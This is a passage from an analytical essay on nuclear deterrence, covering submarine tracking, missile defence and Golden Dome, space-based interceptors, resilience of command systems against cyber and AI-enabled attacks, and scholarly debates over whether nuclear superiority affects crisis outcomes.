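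If a country has only one or two missile submarines at sea, an attacker may be able to follow them from port instead of having to search for them. If the attacker had an independent 60 percent chance of keeping contact with each boat, it would have a 36 percent chance of following both boats in a patrol of two, and an 8 percent chance of following all five in a patrol of five. A second British submarine on patrol would therefore reduce this danger considerably, even though one already carries enough warheads. British and French submarines can disappear into the Atlantic if they leave port without being followed. India is still bringing its first boats into service, and a single loss or mechanical fault could leave it with no missile submarines at sea.

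### What would prove the sceptics wrong

Stefanick and Sanchez would be wrong if a navy could follow several slow, deep, quiet submarines in the open ocean for weeks, with few false contacts, while the submarines used decoys. One long-range detection would not be enough to show this, especially if the submarine was moving fast near the surface. The best test would be for a navy to hunt its own missile submarines with its newest sensors, since it could check every contact against their real positions.

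A government would keep the results secret, but its response to them might be visible. The United States sends its missile submarines out alone because it believes that nobody can find them. If it began to escort them, keep them in defended waters or move many of their warheads to other forces, with no other obvious reason, that might mean its own tests had gone badly. A rival would also find it hard to hide the installation of thousands of long-range seabed sensors across the Atlantic and Pacific.

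The United States is still investing in missile submarines. Since 2013, its navy has given the next class, the Columbia, priority over every other shipbuilding programme, and the Naval Submarine League expects these boats to remain in service until 2080. This investment is some evidence that American officials don't know of a way to reliably find such submarines with their own sensors, but they could be wrong about a rival's sensors.

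## Whether missile defence or attacks on command systems could stop the retaliation

An attacker that can't find every submarine and mobile launcher might still shoot down the missiles they fire, or keep the order to fire from reaching them. Its first strike would already have destroyed most of the missiles, so a defence that would be useless against a full attack may be able to stop the few that are left.

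Suppose the attacker's missile defence has an 80 percent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others. It would have a 33 percent chance of stopping every warhead if five were launched, but only a 1 percent chance if twenty were.

A smaller retaliation also lets the attacker fire more interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has a one-in-three chance of hitting, the chance that *k* of them stop a warhead is

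1 − (2/3)^*k*.

Four interceptors fired at one warhead have an 80 percent chance of stopping it, and eight have a 96 percent chance. The table compares a defence that stops a fixed 80 percent of incoming warheads with one that divides 40 of these interceptors equally among them.

| Warheads fired | Fixed 80%: average getting through | Fixed 80%: chance of stopping all | 40 interceptors: average getting through | 40 interceptors: chance of stopping all |
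|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 33% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10 | 2 | 11% | 2 | 11% |
| 20 | 4 | 1% | 9 | under 0.001% |
| 40 | 8 | 0.01% | 27 | virtually zero |

A defence of this kind makes small gains in first-strike capability much more valuable. Without interceptors, raising the kill probability from 0.90 to 0.95 against 100 launchers with one warhead each increases the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation only from 0.003 percent to 0.6 percent. With the 40 interceptors, the same gain increases it from about 22 percent to about 75 percent. A state that considers only its rival's missiles, or only its rival's interceptors, will therefore underestimate the danger.

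A 75 percent chance would still be far too low for the leader in the earlier example, who needed to be more than 99 percent sure. The calculation also assumes that the interceptors can identify warheads.

### Telling warheads from decoys

The United States relies on the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system to protect its territory from intercontinental missiles. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* listed 44 interceptors in 2021, 40 in Alaska and four in California. The Pentagon plans to start fielding a newer model in 2028, a schedule that GAO, the congressional auditor, called optimistic in 2024.

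These interceptors target warheads in midcourse, the 30 to 45 minutes when the warheads coast through space. With no air to slow light objects, a warhead-shaped balloon follows the same path as a real warhead. The defence must also distinguish warheads from spent booster stages and fuel tanks, according to the summary of a 2010 report by the JASON panel of scientific advisers, as described by the Federation of American Scientists. The physicist Laura Grego has long argued that decoys are a basic weakness of midcourse defence. She co-chaired the American Physical Society study published as *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025).

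Decoys could make the defence in the earlier example much less effective. Suppose each of the five surviving warheads travels with nine decoys that the defence can't distinguish from it. The defence then has 40 interceptors for 50 objects, enough to fire one at each of all but ten. The chance of stopping all five warheads falls from 82 percent to about 0.1 percent. Even if the defence could recognise half the decoys, it would have too few interceptors to fire two at every remaining object.

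War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* says that the ground-based system has not yet been shown to solve this problem. Its few tests were scripted, and none included realistic decoys or several warheads at once. Even with planned improvements, according to the article, the system is unlikely to be reliable against more than a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures in the next 15 years.

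Retaliation could also be large. According to the same article, one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, more than twice the number of American interceptors. Missile defence therefore does little for an attacker that fails to find a submarine. It helps most against a state left with only a few single-warhead missiles on land.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger defence, now called Golden Dome, against missile attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force, who runs the programme, has since described a narrower goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he said in September that the first stage would connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against an attack by a state such as North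 Korea or a decapitation strike (a surprise attack on a country's leaders). A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system with the capabilities in the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its plans. Interceptors in orbit account for about 60 percent of the CBO's total, and Defense One (2026) reports that the cost would drop to $448 billion without them. Guetlein has told Congress that if orbital interceptors for use against rising missiles prove unaffordable, he will not put them into production.

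The Space Force is paying companies to develop these interceptors through a prize contest worth up to $3.2 billion, with flight tests due to begin in 2027. In August Guetlein announced that twelve contractors had passed the first round of ground tests. But UA.News' *SpaceX exits Golden Dome software competition in the US*, relaying a Bloomberg report from November, says officials dropped five firms from parts of the contest for poor results in that round. SpaceX lost its place in the software part but is still competing to build hardware.

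Funding is also uncertain. Trump asked Congress for an additional $18 billion for 2027, but the Senate majority leader has suggested that the request is unlikely to pass. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee also doubts that the programme will get enough money.

Officials defend Golden Dome as a duty to protect Americans from growing threats. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 2025 that China had about 400 intercontinental missiles and Russia about 350, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why the US needs Trump’s Golden Dome* (2025). The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, as saying that the American space industry could solve the technical problems. Supporters outside government add that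 the present system uses technology from the 1990s and early 2000s. An Atlantic Council brief cites a forecast that North Korea will have fifty intercontinental missiles by 2035.

The strongest official evidence for missile defence comes from the Middle East. In his 2026 testimony to Congress, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, described how American, Israeli and allied forces defeated large Iranian attacks, including one with more than 100 ballistic missiles in April 2024 and one with more than 200 that October. These battles show that a networked defence can save many lives. They are weaker evidence about nuclear retaliation, because the missiles flew shorter distances and carried conventional warheads. A defence that stops 95 of 100 conventional missiles has probably succeeded, but if each missile carried a nuclear warhead, the five that got through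 could destroy five cities.

Protecting leaders could in principle make the nuclear balance more stable, since a government that expects to survive a surprise attack has less reason to fire early. But Russian and Chinese planners would see that the same interceptors and sensors might also stop a weakened retaliation. The CBO judged that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm its notional system. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the CBO also found the system could engage a smaller barrage from either country, which is what would remain after a successful first strike.

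### Interceptors in orbit

An interceptor can avoid the decoy problem by hitting a missile in its boost phase, while the engines are burning and before it releases its warheads and decoys. The boost phase lasts three to five minutes on many missiles and less on the fastest. Interceptors on the ground are usually too far away to arrive in time, so designers want to put them in low orbits that pass over the launch sites.

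Satellites in low orbits can't stay above one place. In *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs*, Wright (2018) considers an interceptor that can reach 800 kilometres during a missile's boost phase. It would pass out of range of a launch site in about three and a half minutes, so keeping one or two within range of North Korea at all times would take 300 to 400 satellites.

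Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a 2026 study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, calculated how the number grows with the threat. An interceptor's reach *r* is roughly its speed multiplied by the time it has, which is the missile's burn time minus the time the defence needs to detect the launch and decide to fire. In a simplified form of their method, the number of interceptors needed against *m* missiles launched together is

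*n* = *m* × 4*R*² × sin *L* / *r*²,

where *R* is the Earth's radius and *L* is the northernmost latitude that the interceptors must cover. The table applies this formula to four North Korean missiles and an interceptor with a speed of 4 kilometres a second, the speed that Stein and colleagues think most feasible.

| Missile's burn time | 15 seconds to react | 30 seconds to react | 45 seconds to react |
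|---|---|---|---|
| 289 seconds | 370 | 410 | 460 |
| 190 seconds | 900 | 1,080 | 1,310 |
| 100 seconds | 3,820 | 5,640 | 9,130 |

North Korea's Hwasong-15 has the longest burn time, and the shortest belongs to a hypothetical missile that North Korea may be unable to build. Stein and colleagues find that a defence that took 30 seconds to react would need more than 5,000 interceptors against a base with four such fast-burning missiles. If the defence had to react within 15 seconds, a person would have no time to decide, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

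China's silos would require far more interceptors. Stein and colleagues estimate that a defence against the 110 silos at Hami, the densest of the three new fields, would need several thousand on the most optimistic assumptions and tens of thousands on less optimistic ones. All these figures are for one shot at each missile, and a second shot would double them. Fewer interceptors would be needed if fewer missiles were launched. If a first strike left only five missiles at Hami, with a burn time of 190 seconds, about 1,300 interceptors would be enough for one shot at each, assuming a 30-second reaction time.

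Stein and colleagues put the initial cost of a space-based system at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, depending on the threat. They assume $1.3 million for each interceptor, which they call a best case that the United States is unlikely to achieve. The CBO assumes $22 million for each satellite, about 17 times as much. Its system would need 7,800 satellites to fire twice at each of ten missiles launched at once, and would cost $743 billion over twenty years. Atmospheric drag would force the Space Force to replace each satellite about every five years, so it would have to buy roughly 30,000 over that period. Cheaper rockets would save little, because the CBO already assumes low launch prices and launches make up less than 5 percent of the cost.

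The cheapest case that Stein and colleagues discuss in detail is a satellite constellation against Russia's Sarmat, a heavy missile with a long burn time. They estimate that it would cost about $4 billion initially and $115 million a year to maintain. The yearly figure seems too low, because replacing a fifth of the satellites each year, as they assume, would cost about $800 million. The constellation also might reach a missile only after the missile had released nine of its ten warheads, which would let most of the warheads through.

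### Which countermeasures would survive a first strike

Russia and China have many ways to defeat such a system. They could launch large numbers of missiles at once, including cheap unarmed ones, or attack the satellites with missiles, lasers or explosives already in orbit. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended interceptors at about a fortieth of the interceptors' cost. Russia's and China's existing anti-satellite weapons probably cost much more than the ones in that study. American officials have said that Russia is working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, which could disable satellites over a wide area.

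A first strike would weaken some of these responses. Unarmed missiles in known silos would be as vulnerable as armed ones, and the attacker could bomb ground-based lasers and anti-satellite launchers at the start of the war. Launching many missiles together also requires a working command system. If surviving crews receive their orders at different times, they may fire a few missiles at a time, several minutes apart, instead of twenty at once, and other interceptors will move into range between launches. Disrupting communications could therefore help the attacker's defence even if every order eventually got through.

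Any missile that survives a first strike keeps the countermeasures built into it. Solid-fuel missiles already burn faster than older liquid-fuel ones. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that making a missile only 5 percent heavier could let its engines finish burning in 100 seconds. By the formula above, shortening the burn from 190 seconds to 100 would require about five times as many interceptors. Each warhead could also have its own small engine, so that it leaves the missile as soon as the main engines stop. Russia tested this in 2017. An attacker should worry more about these changes than about a large stock of spare missiles, because even a weak and badly coordinated retaliation would benefit from them.

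The attacker also can't deploy a large constellation in secret. Its rival would see thousands of satellites going into orbit over several years and could use that time to build faster missiles or better decoys. Orbital interceptors might protect the United States somewhat against a few North Korean missiles, at a very high price. Against Russia or China, they would help a first strike much less than you would expect from the simple interception figures.

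### How the order to retaliate gets through

An attacker may not need to destroy or intercept the remaining missiles if nobody can order their launch, which is why the first stage of Golden Dome is meant to protect American leaders. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggests in an 80,000 Hours interview that AI might help a state hack the systems its rival uses to communicate with its submarines.

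Governments protect the order to retaliate mainly by having several people who can give it and several ways to send it. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of cutting each link between the leaders and the missiles. If the links fail independently, the attacker has a 66 percent chance of cutting all of them when there are four, and a 43 percent chance when there are eight. But if all the links depend on the same power supply, software or small group of officers, adding more may help very little.

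The United States built command posts under mountains, and the Soviet Union dug deep shelters. An accurate nuclear warhead can threaten even a deep bunker if the attacker knows its location, so both countries also fitted out aircraft as command posts. From 1961 to 1990, the United States kept one of these aircraft in the air at all times. Its present aircraft can send orders to submarines through a long trailing antenna, and can launch land-based missiles if the underground launch centres no longer respond. But these aircraft need enough warning to take off if they are on the ground, and they can't stay in the air indefinitely.

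Britain's plan for retaliation does not depend on wartime communications. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The instructions reportedly might be to retaliate, hold back, put the submarine under an ally's command or let the captain decide. A British crew can also fire without a code from outside. An attacker that killed the government and silenced every transmitter could therefore still face retaliation, and it would have no way to know what the letters said.

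Russia's Perimeter system may pass launch authority to surviving officers. By most accounts, it can also launch rockets that broadcast firing orders by radio as they fly over the country, so it needs few intact communications on the ground. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty. Outsiders know little about its present condition, but an attacker would have to take it into account.

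Both arrangements carry a risk that ordinary command links do not, because the officers must judge whether their country has been destroyed and might take a long communications failure as evidence that it has. A cyber operation that cut off a British submarine would not stop its captain from firing, and might make him more likely to open the letter. Smaller nuclear powers may have fewer separate links and fewer people who can order a launch. That makes their command systems easier to disable, especially if leaders refuse to share authority because they fear their own officers.

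### Attacks through computers

A cyber operation against a command system might slow it down, deprive leaders of information or feed them false information. A delay of half an hour could defeat a plan to launch missiles on warning, and a delay of several hours would give the attacker time to look for launchers that escaped the first blow. Delay would matter much less for a submarine at sea, which can wait for weeks. But false information could make leaders retaliate sooner, or against an attack that had not happened.

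The attacker would struggle to know whether the operation would work, because it can't test the attack by switching off its rival's nuclear command network. It could rehearse on a copy, but the copy would be only as good as the attacker's intelligence about equipment that the rival keeps secret. The rival may also unknowingly end the attacker's access by replacing a machine or correcting a fault, and the attacker might not find out until the war began.

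A cyber operation against command systems, like other causes of command failure, could block all retaliation or none of it. An operation with a 70 percent chance of blocking every order might leave a 30 percent chance that every surviving weapon will fire. A leader who would not accept a 10 percent chance of losing several cities has no reason to accept that risk. Cyber operations might therefore be more useful as part of an attack that would go ahead anyway than as the reason for starting one.

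A state cannot easily use a secret cyber capability to intimidate its rival in peacetime. If a government revealed that it had entered a rival's command network, the rival would look for the intruder and remove it, whereas a missile remains dangerous after its owner has displayed it. Keeping the access secret preserves its value in war but gives the rival no reason to back down beforehand.

A rival that discovers the intrusion by itself may assume the worst. Spies might want access to a command network only to learn about an attack in advance, but the same access might let them disable the network later, and the defender may not be able to tell which they intended. The spies might not have been looking for nuclear forces at all, since some networks and satellites also serve conventional forces. In quiet times a government would probably repair the damage and protest. During a crisis, its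 leaders might think they were about to lose the ability to give orders. They might then let junior commanders fire without further permission, or fire first themselves. In the earlier *S* / *R* model, the discovery raises both *q*, their estimate of the chance of attack, and *R*, the harm they expect from waiting.

### What AI hacking tests say about isolated networks

AI developers and government institutes test how well AI models can attack computers, usually by asking them to find flaws in software or move through a practice network. The best models have improved quickly at both. This is good evidence that AI reduces the skilled labour an attack requires, and so lets a state examine more software and try more approaches. States with few specialists may gain the most. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems, though they may be slow to change old equipment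 that commanders trust.

Such tests provide much weaker evidence about nuclear command networks. Governments try to isolate these networks from the internet, and some of the equipment is old, unusual or secret. A model attacking a practice network is also given access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Isolation does not always protect a network. In 2010, researchers discovered a program that had damaged machines at Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. But that operation reportedly required long preparation and rehearsals on similar machines, and it slowed Iran's nuclear programme without stopping it.

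Tests also usually measure how often a model succeeds at one task, sometimes over many attempts. To block retaliation, a model would have to defeat several systems at once, at a chosen moment and on the first real attempt. A model with a 30 percent chance against each of five independent systems would have about a 0.2 percent chance of defeating all five. At 90 percent each, it would have a 59 percent chance. AI progress could make a large difference, but a high score on a practice network does not show that a model has reached 90 percent against real command systems. More relevant evidence would come from tests on faithful copies of those systems, with human defenders trying to stop the attack, and governments would have good reason to keep the results secret.

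The risk from discovered intrusions could grow much sooner than the ability to block an order. If AI makes intrusions easier, more states will attempt them, and defenders using AI will probably find more of them. During a crisis, defenders may find some in networks that support nuclear forces, and leaders would have to decide how to respond before knowing whether the intruder could have done any harm.

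## Whether governments act as if small differences matter

No formula for surviving warheads can predict how a leader will react to finding an intruder in her command network, because her reaction depends on how much less secure she thinks she has become. Past behaviour is a better guide. According to *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, the theory of the nuclear revolution implies that rational governments have no reason to care whether the nuclear balance favours their opponents. If governments have cared anyway, either the theory is incomplete or they have misjudged their own security.

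To judge whether a government thinks small differences matter, its spending on finding the other side's nuclear weapons is better evidence than its spending on protecting its own. This is especially true if the government knew that many of the other side's weapons would survive. Protective spending can't settle the question, because both supporters and critics of the nuclear revolution theory would expect a government to buy quieter submarines. In *Roundtable XXIII-11* by Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), Glaser says that the theory's supporters always wanted the United States to keep several kinds of nuclear forces in case one became vulnerable.

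### Hunting Soviet submarines and mobile missiles

The United States spent heavily on tracking Soviet nuclear forces during the Cold War. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015) presents evidence that American intelligence could often locate Soviet weapons that outside experts thought safe.

In the 1950s, most RAND analysts believed that Soviet secrecy made it impossible to find Soviet bomber bases. But American interviewers had questioned more than 300,000 people who returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and obtained detailed maps of military sites. Spy planes and then satellites supplied the rest. Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who knew about this intelligence, complained in 1960 that his colleagues looked like "a set of babes in the woods" to Air Force audiences. He also knew that Soviet crews needed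 six to eight hours just to load their bombers.

Submarines were harder to find, but geography helped the US Navy. Early Soviet missile submarines had to come close to the United States to fire, and most had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain on the way. In the deep ocean, temperature and pressure trap sound in a layer where it can travel for hundreds of miles, and the Navy put microphones on the seabed to listen. The microphones gave only a rough position, but that was enough to send an attack submarine to the right area, and it could then follow the Soviet boat, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the ones they were following. A former intelligence official told Green and a co-author that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed the entire deployed fleet "on a signal."

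The Soviet Union responded with longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay in defended waters near home. A spy ring inside the US Navy had told Moscow much about the threat. The Americans then built ships that towed very sensitive sonar, and reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Neither government treated the security of these submarines as settled. But Glaser points out that the submarines were most vulnerable when Soviet silos were still very hard to destroy, so Moscow probably never lost its ability to retaliate.

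The clearest sign that Washington valued partial success is its effort to target Soviet mobile missiles. The Soviet Union deployed its first road-mobile ICBM, the SS-25, in 1985. In July of that year a presidential directive ordered the development, "on an urgent basis," of a way to attack such missiles. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, the standard was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. An attack that just met this standard would have left a quarter to half of the missiles, so American officials paid for a capability that, even if it worked as planned, could not have spared the United States from retaliation.

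How close they came is unclear. A mobile ICBM travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, guards and a field kitchen, and the crews may talk to each other by radio. Analysts who listened for long enough could learn which code words stood for which launch sites. Long and Green think the United States had some success with this method, but the evidence is indirect. The two pages on the subject in the agency's history are redacted. A Russian officer wrote that intercepted signals had revealed the positions of the Soviet Union's rail-mobile missiles, but he was citing the Western press.

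The government also worked on an enormously expensive stealth drone that could watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it after the Cold War ended. Officials who already had a dependable way to track the launchers would have had less reason to pay for the drone. By 1988 the Air Force could also retarget ten of its ICBMs in just under twelve minutes. A launcher moving at 20 km/h could travel about four kilometres in that time, and the ICBMs would still have to fly to their targets.

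Sceptics often cite the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraqi missile launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green consider this a poor comparison because the Americans had not studied where the Iraqis would hide the launchers and were using conventional bombs, and because the Iraqi crews avoided radio by relying on landlines and couriers. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear state would accept such slow contact with its weapons. That is a reasonable guess about peacetime, but the Iraqi example shows that a determined defender can stay off the radio.

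Long and Green present evidence that makes it hard to argue that second-strike forces were automatically secure, but they don't claim that an American first strike would have succeeded at any point. Their evidence also doesn't settle why American leaders wanted to threaten forces they could not expect to destroy completely.

### Why the superpowers kept competing

Green tried to answer this in his book *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), based on about 20,000 pages of American documents, mostly from 1969 to 1979. By then both superpowers could retaliate, and the theory of the nuclear revolution implies that they should have relaxed. Green argues that they had good reasons to keep competing. Small technical changes could make a government unsure whether it could still retaliate in ten years. That doubt might make it more careful about starting a crisis, or lead it to spend money on protecting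 its forces instead of on something more threatening. The side causing the doubt might also reassure its allies. In Green's view, it could gain all this while remaining vulnerable to retaliation itself.

Wohlstetter had written that a retaliatory force is of no use unless it clears all six of its hurdles. Green disagrees, and argues that an attacker also gains something by overcoming even one of its rival's protections.

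He also explains why Washington competed in some ways and negotiated in others. The United States was good at technology, but its leaders doubted that Congress would pay for a long race to build more weapons, so they sought treaties that capped the number of missiles but did not limit their accuracy. James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made a treaty harder to verify. A government that wanted only to stay able to retaliate would have had little reason to welcome that difficulty.

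A State Department assessment from November 1976 predicted that once the United States had deployed its new MX missile, a first strike in the mid-1980s could destroy nearly 90 percent of Soviet strategic warheads. The assessment called this "a reasonably close approximation of a disarming first strike." But if the Soviet Union had about 10,000 warheads, a tenth of them would be 1,000, which is still enough to destroy every large American city. Either the officials set a very high bar for what the Soviet Union needed to deter an attack, or they were looking at the percentage of warheads destroyed rather than the number left.

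Jervis would have taken the second explanation as support for his view that leaders applied pre-nuclear ideas to nuclear weapons. However, Green also found many documents in which American leaders said bluntly that there was a nuclear stalemate. They understood that the Soviet Union could destroy their country, but still thought better weapons were worth having. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, questioned whether the size of the Soviet retaliatory force would have no effect on a president's resolve in a crisis. If leaders like Kissinger made a mistake, it was about what an advantage could do for them.

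Jervis accepted part of this in his reply in the roundtable introduced by Gavin, writing that American leaders had hoped more strongly than he had realised to escape mutual vulnerability. As an academic he could say that superiority was useless, but leaders felt obliged to bring the country through a war as well as possible. He still thought his theory explained how the superpowers behaved abroad, because both treated all-out war as an unimaginable disaster and tried to avoid crises. A government that ignored the theory when buying weapons might therefore still follow it when it risked having to use them.

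Glaser and Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who studies China's nuclear strategy, think the documents support Green's argument less than he claims. Cunningham found no clear account of how an incomplete first-strike capability would make Soviet leaders back down. Glaser noticed that officials seldom asked how many Soviet weapons would survive, or how Moscow would react during the years it took to build an American weapon. Kissinger raised the possibility of having fewer bombers because they could not reach Soviet targets quickly, which is odd if he was worried about the American ability to retaliate.

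Green replies that leaders had little time, that the most sensitive assessments are still secret, and that any open plan to undermine Soviet deterrence would have leaked and failed in Congress. All of this could be true, but missing documents can't confirm his theory. His stronger argument is that they don't confirm the rival view either. If leaders had believed the stalemate was permanent, some should have asked why they were paying for weapons to break it, and he found few who did.

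Green found that civilian leaders in three administrations chose these weapons, contrary to an older explanation that the armed forces wanted them and civilians gave in. Under President Carter, the Air Force was willing to give up nearly all its ability to destroy hardened targets if it could keep the B-1 bomber. But as Scott Sagan noted in discussing Green's book, written policy is an imperfect guide to what a military will do. In 1974 the White House told nuclear war planners to include options that spared Soviet cities. Officials discovered in the 1980s that the planners had defined "city" in a way that meant these attacks would have destroyed the cities anyway.

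In *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, Perkovich (2021) objects that Green criticises a straw-man version of the theory. The objection is fair if Green means that the theory implies a government should ignore its rival's weapons, but Green and Glaser largely agree that it allows sensible precautions. The objection is less convincing about American weapons, because governments do not buy more accurate missiles to protect their submarines. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of Green and other critics, accepts that nuclear states face pressure to compete but finds that this pressure varies considerably between states. It also finds that fear of unintended escalation still discourages war between vulnerable states.

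The archives contradict the prediction that governments stop caring about advantages once both sides can retaliate, at least for the United States. They give much weaker evidence that the advantages were useful. Green shows what American officials hoped to gain, but we would need Soviet documents, many of which are still closed, to know whether they gained it.

### Counting crises and threats

Another test is whether the state with more nuclear weapons usually gets its way in a crisis. Kroenig (2013) examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, four of them in South Asia, according to South Asian Voices. He counted a state as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent, and as successful if it achieved its basic goals. He looked at each pair of states from both sides, so the 20 crises gave him 52 observations.

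By his count, superior states won a little over half the time and inferior ones about a sixth. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his later book, reports that superior states were "over ten times more likely" to achieve their goals. The simple success rates differ by a factor of three or four, so the larger figure depends on the statistical model he used.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They examined more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. About a fifth of the threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded, compared with about a third of those by states without nuclear weapons. After adjusting for other differences, they found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats work better.

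The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest, because the researchers asked different questions. Kroenig asked whether having more weapons helps against another nuclear power, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly asked whether having any helps, and many of the targets in their study had none. They also looked only at demands for change, so a state that successfully defends what it already has can count as a winner in Kroenig's study without appearing in theirs. If superior states were more often defending the status quo, they might have won because, as Jervis argued, defenders usually care more about what is at stake.

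The results also depend on how researchers define winning. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, as the United States had demanded. But Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Researchers could reasonably record the outcome as either an American victory or a compromise.

With so few cases, such choices matter a lot. Kroenig's 52 observations come from 26 pairs of states, and the superior side won in about 14 pairs and the inferior side in about four. If we recorded three of the superior side's wins as wins for the inferior side, their success rates would change from 54 and 15 percent to 42 and 27 percent. The 26 pairs are also not independent, because they come from only 20 crises and some crises count more than once.

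The crises that happen are also not a random sample. A weaker state may avoid a confrontation it expects to lose, in which case superiority has an effect but there is no crisis to count. Or it may challenge a stronger rival only when it cares unusually strongly about the issue, which would make superiority look less useful than it is. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that crises follow several different logics. That would explain why researchers have found no effect, a limited effect or a substantial one, depending on the cases and methods they chose.

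Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed Kroenig's data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the survivability of a state's weapons seemed to matter more than their number. This would fit the theory of the nuclear revolution fairly well. But they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so small a sample, and that warning applies to their own result as much as to Kroenig's.

Critics on both sides of the wider debate also dislike Kroenig's measure. Long and Green say that superiority depends on the ability to find the enemy's weapons and strike them by surprise, which warhead counts don't capture. Jervis thought that some of the confrontations were too minor for nuclear weapons to have mattered. Kroenig's later book added case studies, but Glaser objected in an H-Diplo roundtable that it did not overcome the established arguments for why superiority loses its value under mutual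 vulnerability. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) finds that advocates of superiority have used historical evidence selectively and that the original documents often contradict them.

Even if Kroenig is right, his results provide little evidence about small gains, because many of his cases involve very large differences, such as the American lead over the Soviet Union in the 1950s. We can't infer from them that a president would be bolder if she could destroy 90 percent of a rival's launchers instead of 85.

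### Players with a cyber weapon

Researchers can change one condition at a time in a war game, which they cannot do with historical cases. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran one with 580 players and described it in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Groups of players advised the leader of a nuclear-armed state during a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some groups had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system had a similar weakness, some faced both conditions, and some neither.

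The players who knew that their own command system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. This is evidence against the simplest fear about small gains, which is that a frightened government will fire before it loses the ability to. But some of them did want to let subordinates launch without further orders, or to automate part of the response. The cyber weapon caused more problems, because groups that had one tended to trust it too much and to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

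This suggests that governments may react more dangerously to an advantage of their own than to a weakness. The result is plausible but tentative. The organisers told the players that the cyber weapon existed and roughly what it could do, while a real president would hear from advisers who disagreed about whether it would work. The players also knew that nobody would die. Many had relevant experience, but they had not lived with responsibility for nuclear weapons, which Jervis thought had made American presidents more anxious to have every possible advantage. The 580 players also decided in groups, so the game produced far fewer than 580 independent decisions.

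### Why China is building more missiles

China is the most important current case, partly because its earlier behaviour fitted the theory so well. For decades it kept a small nuclear force and did not try to match the superpowers. Cunningham writes that a book testing the theory on China would probably be titled *The Revolution that Succeeded*. Green admits that his own theory can't explain China's Cold War policy.

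Beijing then changed course. Its arsenal grew by about sixty warheads, or 17 percent, between January 2022 and January 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). It has also built the three silo fields, more mobile launchers and an early-warning system. These additions suggest that Beijing fears a first strike. The silos add most to its security if it can launch their missiles on warning of an attack.

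In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan used Chinese-language sources to study the reasons for China's nuclear policy. They found that Chinese strategists thought the United States had become more willing to use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war. The strategists also worried that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could weaken China's retaliation. They expected Washington to rely more on nuclear weapons as China's conventional forces improved, so those improvements made China feel less secure about the nuclear balance. This is some of the best public evidence that fear was a motive. But strategists do not make the decisions, and some may have been explaining a policy that China's leaders had chosen for other reasons.

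One alternative is that China wants protection for a conventional war over Taiwan. A US president who is sure that China can retaliate may be less willing to threaten nuclear use or to intervene at all. Another is that China wants status. In September 2025 it paraded nuclear missiles for launch from land, sea and air in Beijing, which did not make them harder to destroy. China is also much richer than it was, and may be buying a force that earlier leaders would have wanted if they could have afforded it.

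When the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, it already had very accurate submarine missiles, yet China's arsenal grew slowly for nearly two more decades. Fear of these weapons therefore can't fully explain China's buildup, unless Beijing took a long time to act on it. Golden Dome, the missile defence President Trump ordered in 2025, can't explain the decision to build the silos either, because satellite photographs revealed them in 2021, though it could still affect how many of them China fills.

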